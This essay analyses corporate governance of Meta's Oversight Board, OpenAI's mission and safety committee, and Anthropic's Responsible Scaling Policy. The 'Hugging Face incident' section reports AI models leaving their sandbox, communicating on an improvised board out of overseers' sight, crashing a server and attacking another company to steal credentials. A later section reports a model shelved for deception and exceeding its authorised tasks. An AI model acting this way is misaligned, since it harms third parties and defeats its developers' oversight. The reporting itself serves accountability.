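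Even the label "implemented" can mean little. In 2023, after a case about Brazil's presidential election, the board asked Meta to create a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to report the results publicly. Meta announced in June 2025 that it had built such a framework. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing how well its enforcement worked.

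Other changes are easier to see. Since 2024 Meta has told people which rule it thinks their post broke. In early 2025 it began letting users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short educational exercise, and nearly 3 million people started one within three months. Meta also relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. The board's researchers then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number using the word rose by 19.5%. But the later of the two periods they compared included Israel's killing of the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, which may explain part of the rise.

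### A separate system for prominent accounts

Meta's cross-check programme gives posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before the company removes them. When the board asked about cross-check during the Trump case, Facebook answered that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, using documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that it covered millions of users. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook conceded that it should not have given that answer.

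The board then examined the programme in an advisory opinion. Meta admitted to the board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. Posts that broke the rules stayed up for days, and some for weeks or months, while they waited for review. Posts spread fastest in their first days, so a threat or an intimate picture published without consent could do most of its damage before anyone acted. The board made 32 recommendations. Meta changed how it compiles and audits the list of protected users, and reported that nine out of ten reviews in the first half of 2023 took 96% less time than before.

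This was probably the board's most useful investigation, but it began only because of a leak. Until then the board had relied on Meta's description of its own system and had no way to find out that the description was wrong.

The Oversight Board still knows less about Meta's cross-check programme than one might expect. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to the protest movement No Kings. Cross-check exists partly to prevent such mistakes with important civic groups, but the board said in its October statement that it remained unclear why the movement's accounts were not in the programme.

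### January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It also stopped scanning automatically for violations it considered less severe. Zuckerberg blamed the old system for "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but Meta published no error rates to support that claim.

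Meta had not consulted the board about the changes. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that one of the board's co-chairs said they came as a "surprise". Zuckerberg had reportedly discussed them with only a handful of people at the company. The charter lets Meta ask the board for advice on its policies but does not require it to. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and civil society groups urged all the board's members to resign, arguing that the members had "no real power". The co-chairs replied that the board would keep ruling on cases and making recommendations that Meta had to answer.

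In April the board issued its first decisions since the change. It accused Meta of acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment. It ordered Meta to take down three posts supporting the anti-immigrant riots in Britain in 2024, but let Meta leave up two videos that objected to transgender people using women's toilets and competing in girls' sport. Platformer's *The Oversight Board gives Meta a pass on anti-trans posts* asked whether the board was losing its independence.

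That suspicion may be unfair. The board's stated purpose is to protect free expression, and it had spent four years telling Meta that it removed too much political speech, so its members could have reached the same result without any pressure from Meta. The more serious problem is that no ruling on a single post could restore the old rules. Meta had used its power to amend them, and the board could only recommend that it reconsider.

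Meta has since consulted the board about a later stage of the same policy. In the second half of 2025, it asked what to consider when expanding Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced fact-checkers in the United States, to other countries. In September 2026, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reports that the board saw advantages for free expression but warned of risks. In its October statement, the board also held Meta to the promise of more speech and fewer mistakes in Zuckerberg's announcement, and cited the removal of the No Kings account as a failure to keep it.

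### Has it changed Meta?

Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the board with real independence, meaningful reforms, and exposing processes that nobody outside Meta could see, but as her title suggests, she is still critical of the project. Gowder (2023), in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, treats the board as a way for a platform to constrain itself, though only "up to a point."

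The reservation seems right. The board has had most influence on how Meta applies its rules, how quickly it corrects mistakes and what it tells the people it penalises. These things matter to someone who has lost an account or a post. The board also publishes its reasons, so journalists and campaigners can quote them when Meta makes the same mistake again. But Meta loses almost nothing by restoring one post, and it has kept more consequential decisions for itself. In 2022 Meta asked the board for an opinion on moderating posts about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing safety. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* recalled critics' fear that Facebook would take back the decisions once the stakes were high enough, but it also said the board had "changed Facebook for the better".

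### Less money, more kinds of cases

The trust protects the money Meta has already paid, but Meta decides whether to pay more. In 2024 it added $30 million, which the trust's chair said would fund the board through 2027. In April 2026 Meta told members it might stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026). It had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts, and the staff expected layoffs. In May the board announced another $13 million from Meta to fund it through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

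In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of the board calls its dependence on Meta's money a vulnerability but insists that this has not compromised its independence. The October 2026 statement is some evidence for this, since the board criticised Meta sharply only months after the company had considered cutting off its funding. But funding cuts can weaken the board even if its members are willing to criticise Meta, because a smaller staff can prepare fewer cases and has less time to check whether Meta did what it said it would.

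The board's remit has grown. In 2026 it began reviewing Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, long a common complaint among users, on a trial basis. By June it was raising "due process concerns", according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The board would also like to work for other companies, which could reduce its dependence on Meta. This would require changes to its legal documents, according to Quartz (2026), and the charter lets Meta veto charter amendments. As of April, Meta had declined to go ahead, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

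### A board for AI companies

Several members think AI companies should copy the board's model. Yoshino and Lemos make the general case in *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel applies it to the 80-page document in which Anthropic sets out how its AI model Claude should behave. She considers the document "about vibes, not rights" and wants outside oversight of it. These members are recommending their own institution while its only funder is losing interest, but they also know its weaknesses better than most.

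The founding member's proposal in Just Security is meant to correct some of those weaknesses. The company would have no part in choosing the overseers, and an industry-wide fund could pay them. The overseers would have binding authority. They could also issue guidance before a risk grew, because waiting for individual complaints would be too slow for AI. Investors would receive their findings along with other information that matters to a company's value.

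A rival proposal, excerpted by The Living Library, is for each AI lab to build an internal court that would interpret ambiguous rules for the lab's models and build up precedent through its rulings. Its proponents think this would work "far better" than Meta's board. The court might well be faster and more consistent, and a lab's staff would understand the models better than outsiders do. But the company would still be interpreting its own rules, so its interpretations could become more orderly while remaining just as convenient for it.

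An outside board would face a different difficulty at an AI company, whose most dangerous decisions may be about whether to train or release a model at all. Meta could let its board make final decisions on single posts because it has billions of them and can restore a deleted one. An AI company could let outsiders rule on a chatbot's answer just as easily. But a wrong release can be impossible to reverse, and a binding ruling against a release could cost the company billions of dollars. Meta has never given its board power over a decision of that size.

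## OpenAI's duty to benefit all of humanity

OpenAI has given a committee the power to stop the company from releasing an AI model, even one that has passed the company's own risk tests. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, so they are less independent of the company than the members of Meta's Oversight Board. But these directors owe their loyalty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders, and two state attorneys general can ask how they are pursuing it.

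That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity.

### The wording of the mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its original certificate of incorporation promised technology that would "benefit the public" and stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person." The certificate did not mention AGI. OpenAI later replaced this purpose with its present mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

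In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter of principles for carrying out its mission. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify whether "most" is measured by wages or by number of workers. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at every job done on a computer but at no job done by hand. If computer work earned 60% of all wages but employed only 40% of workers, the system would be AGI by the first measure but not the second. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" is even vaguer, since almost any useful product benefits somebody and none benefits everybody equally.

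The Charter also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." People who are owed a fiduciary duty, such as clients or shareholders, can normally sue to enforce it, but humanity cannot. A published statement of principles also does not create a legal duty by itself. But the nonprofit's directors do have legal duties under Delaware law, and the state's attorney general represents the people the directors are supposed to benefit.

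The Charter's most specific promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Outsiders would easily notice if OpenAI kept this promise. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and has the right values, and it can keep competing if it finds that either condition isn't met. The promise is still on the company's website. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company has given little indication of how it now views the promise.

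American charities also describe their mission every year in a public tax form. OpenAI changed its description six times over nine filings, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*. The form for 2023 gave the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The form for 2024, released in November 2025, mentioned neither safety nor financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, pointed out the change in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* and thinks it signals that profit now has priority over safety. OpenAI says its goal is the same despite the new phrasing.

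OpenAI has a reasonable case for omitting "safely". The new sentence comes almost word for word from the 2018 Charter, and a nonprofit's legal purpose is set out in its certificate, not its tax form. The omission of the phrase about financial return is harder to dismiss, because the form appeared within weeks of a restructuring that removed the limits on what investors could earn. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) also described its work as guided by five "core principles", separate from the Charter and starting with "Democratization".

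### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, but its share of the profits was capped and it had no vote on the board. Formally, the directors could put the mission ahead of the interests of OpenAI's funders.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Nobody had a right to appeal the dismissal, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back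 within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

According to the employees' open letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." This is a defensible reading of the Charter, since the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. But staff with shares and other job offers were never likely to accept it.

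The directors probably did not dismiss Altman over a particular danger. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Candour still matters to the mission, because directors cannot apply the mission to decisions they never hear about. The board used its legal power to act on its own reading of its duty, but employees and an investor without that power made the decision impossible to sustain.

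### Deciding when AGI exists

Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology originally covered only what OpenAI made before AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The arrangement was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control. It also gave OpenAI a commercial motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to insist that nothing yet qualified.

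The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a contract of this value. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed the year before to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could apply that test more easily than the Charter's, but it measures profit rather than what a system can do. A popular enough advertising business might pass it, even though a system that cured diseases would fail if the treatments were sold at cost.

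In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, whose board had previously had the final say. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel's decision would matter less than the board's would have before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

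In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. The payments therefore no longer depend on a finding that AGI exists. This may have avoided a dispute over whether it does, since Altman, according to Not For Private Gain, has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

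Microsoft got an outside party to interpret "AGI" because it had billions of dollars at stake and could bargain for this, while the public had to rely on two attorneys general to bargain over the rest of OpenAI's mission.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Investors had just put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan too. After they objected, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge.

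OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company and holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

In return, OpenAI made 20 commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with "safety and security issues". The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the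 same information as its directors.

Suppose a new model falls just within the company's limits for release, and waiting two months for more tests would cost $500 million. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against a small risk of serious harm, but OpenAI's directors cannot. They can still count what the public would lose by waiting, since that is part of the mission, and they might argue that the company needs the $500 million for safety research that serves the mission. A director who wanted the revenue could therefore make a respectable argument for releasing the model without waiting.

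The agreements divide the six powers over the duty more widely than Delaware law alone would.

| Power | Who holds it since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| To write the duty | OpenAI wrote the mission and the Charter; the attorneys general negotiated the rules for safety decisions |
| To interpret it | The directors and the committee, or a San Francisco court if California disputes their reading |
| To judge compliance | The committee, and the attorneys general, who can question OpenAI's leaders at regular meetings |
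| To amend it | OpenAI, with the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to California for a change to the company's mission |
| To complain | Mainly the attorneys general |
| To sanction a breach | The committee can hold back a model, and a court can give orders if an attorney general sues |

OpenAI must also warn California before it significantly changes the committee's authority. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto over such changes, so he could stop one only by persuading OpenAI to reconsider or by going to court. Several of the nonprofit's powers last only while it holds its special stock, and its own board decides whether to give up that stock. However, OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without California's consent, and the notice requirement makes it hard to weaken the duty quietly.

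### An undefined phrase

The ban on considering profit applies only to "safety and security issues", a phrase that no public document defines. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, or the contract that is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions. The passages quoted in the memorandum do show that the resolution covers the development and deployment of models.

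Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon is surely a safety issue, but other decisions are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also repeats a rumour that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it cleverer and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The company could treat using that technique as an engineering decision about cost or as a safety decision about oversight. If it is only an engineering decision, the directors may take shareholders' profits into account.

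OpenAI's directors and managers therefore decide, at least at first, whether the strict rule applies to them. California could ask the court to decide instead, and the memorandum doesn't require the judge to defer to OpenAI's reading. But the attorney general would first have to find out how OpenAI had classified a decision, and that classification is unlikely to be public.

### A committee with few staff

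The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He also said its questions or requests for data had held up a release "many other times", and that the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony was sworn, and delays hurt a company in a close race. But he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether before or after the agreements of October 2025. The committee may have met no resistance because the delays were short.

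The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the company board it supervises. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one who did not. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, and suggests that OpenAI was looking for good publicity. It may have been, but a prominent safety researcher with no seat on the company's board is presumably the kind of director the attorneys general had in mind.

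The same critics point to directors' outside interests. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. Their stakes raise the question of who counts as an independent director, though they do not show that the contract was bad for OpenAI. The agreements leave the company's own board to decide which directors are independent.

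Part-time directors also need staff to check what a large AI company tells them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role.

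In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year, up from the $7.6 million it gave in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The pledge is about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which Not For Private Gain values at nearly $200 billion. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that people tend to focus on the money, but that it is equally important whether OpenAI's product "is serving humanity as they envisioned".

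In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on all 20 commitments. It found the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, often for lack of evidence to the contrary. It considered three potentially breached, including the rule on safety decisions and the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The raters had opposed the restructuring, but their ratings are fairly cautious and give OpenAI credit for Kolter's two delays.

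OpenAI has since filled Christiano's seat, one of the two commitments that were not yet due. The other was to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward its mission. OpenAI had not published a report by September, and none seems to have appeared since, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that it still has time. Until it reports, outsiders have no official account of what the committee did in its first year under the agreements.

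### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring of 2026, models that OpenAI was training got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet. By 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately were communicating on an improvised message board. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server, which also wiped the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

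The agents found another way to communicate and got out again. About 700 of them took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. OpenAI later called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI, and acknowledged that it had not been running its software for monitoring models' reasoning on those evaluations.

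Restarting the evaluations was a safety decision by any definition. It is harder to tell whether anyone broke the rule about considering only the mission, because that rule concerns directors' reasons rather than their results. If engineers restarted the tests because they underestimated the danger, they made a serious mistake, but no director put profit first. If directors approved the restart to protect a product launch, they broke the rule. Outsiders could distinguish the two cases only through minutes, messages or witnesses.

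The public does not know whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. Poor governance at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain, however, considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

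OpenAI was more cautious afterwards. It paused some training and testing when Astra neared the level of hacking ability that the company calls critical. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

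This is the clearest public example of OpenAI giving up a planned release for safety reasons. It is less certain whether the mission was the reason for the decision. OpenAI cited its own standards, and it is not publicly known whether the committee played any part. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, especially for a company under investigation because its agents had broken into someone else's computers. OpenAI's commercial interests probably favoured waiting too, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if those interests favoured release.

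### Outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The company linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

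| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal models |
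| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see material that outsiders normally cannot, including unreleased models and training data. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

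The assessors can still see far less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee might well decide to keep quiet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and often approves the investigators. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from the companies' own announcements.

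OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Security is a legitimate reason for some limits, since the assessors will handle some of the company's most sensitive models, but Altman had already promised more. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were necessary at all.

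In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a first step but observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might discover that a model is deceptive, but its assignment does not include checking whether the directors considered profit when deciding how to respond. The assessments could still help the committee, which would no longer have to rely only on the company's staff to learn how dangerous a model is.

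### Musk v. Altman

For two years it looked as if a court might decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-making business, and asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal.

Musk first had to show that he could sue, because the law mostly leaves the enforcement of charitable purposes to attorneys general. In October 2025, OpenAI argued that he had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). Musk relied on a statute that, he said, lets donors sue if a charity solicited their gifts and then misused them. On 30 April 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether OpenAI had solicited his gifts (MLex, *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute*,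 2026).

At the three-week trial in Oakland, two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and John Coates of Harvard, one of the two, said it had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. Their testimony is substantial evidence against the charge that the founders had stolen a charity, but a nonprofit can grow richer without keeping AI beneficial.

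On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit had passed, and Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors did not move on to the other questions. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

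Musk's charitable trust claim could not rely on harm from before August 2021, by which time OpenAI had had a for-profit arm for two years and had taken Microsoft's first $1 billion. Time limits suit a sudden breach better than gradual change. A plaintiff may have little to complain about at the first small step, but may be too late to sue once the direction is obvious. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes from the case that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purposes. Musk was also an awkward representative of humanity because he owns a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

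Musk promised to appeal, but he generally cannot do so until the whole case is over. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending, and in July the judge sent both sides to a mediator, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported. Musk had asked her on 19 May to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. By the autumn she had not entered that judgment and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis. The appeal by Musk's company xAI that some news reports mention concerns a separate trade-secrets lawsuit, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

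An attorney general can sue OpenAI without having given it money. California's attorney general sued it in November 2026, citing the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others.

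## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would measure how dangerous its models were becoming and pause if its safeguards were not ready. This was far more precise than its rival OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, which contains no test for when the company should stop building a more powerful model. But Anthropic kept the power to rewrite the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause.

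### The promise of 2023

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) dealt only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage directly caused by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on American standards for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models at ASL-2, for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities but little practical use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

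Each level required safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had to have experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

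Anthropic designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The tests would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. If a model fell just short of the trigger at 99 units, Anthropic would test it again at 396, well below 600.

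Anthropic advertised its commitment to pause in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies. It called the commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of a policy that it was "unilaterally adopting".

### How the clause changed

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic had found it could not reliably measure, and replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.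 These reasons are sensible, but an outsider could have checked a fixed test more easily than a general argument.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. That May, it put ASL-3 protections into use for the first time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect the same month, excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. The argument may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it first had to meet it, which is likely to raise suspicion.

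By then the pause clause had also become milder. It changed much more in version 3.0.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic promised if its safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To pause training or delay release |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | To use temporary safeguards that were as good; failing that, to withdraw the model or delete its weights; and to pause training of equally capable models until security was ready |
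| 3.0 | February 2026 | To delay its most capable models only if it had a clear lead or its relevant competitors all had strong safety measures |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, though it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Neither of the policy's two conditions for a delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence about considering a pause, which it called a clarification because nothing had ever stopped it from pausing voluntarily.

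Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. As in earlier versions, the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that appoints most of its directors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose the changes. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Version 2.2 was more explicit that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording later.

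Managers interpret the policy and draft its amendments. The Trust cannot veto amendments, although it could in principle choose directors who would vote against one. But a large enough majority of shareholders can override the Trust with the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter describe.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The American government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, which made rules for the whole industry less likely.

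Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit. It amended the duty openly instead, which at least let outsiders see what had changed.

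Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had developed the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, before joining Anthropic in 2025. He thinks a promise to pause made little sense without similar promises from other developers. Some competitors would have treated Anthropic's pause as an opportunity. The evidence of danger would probably still have been ambiguous, so governments might have dismissed the pause as a false alarm. He does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so he would rather they admitted it.

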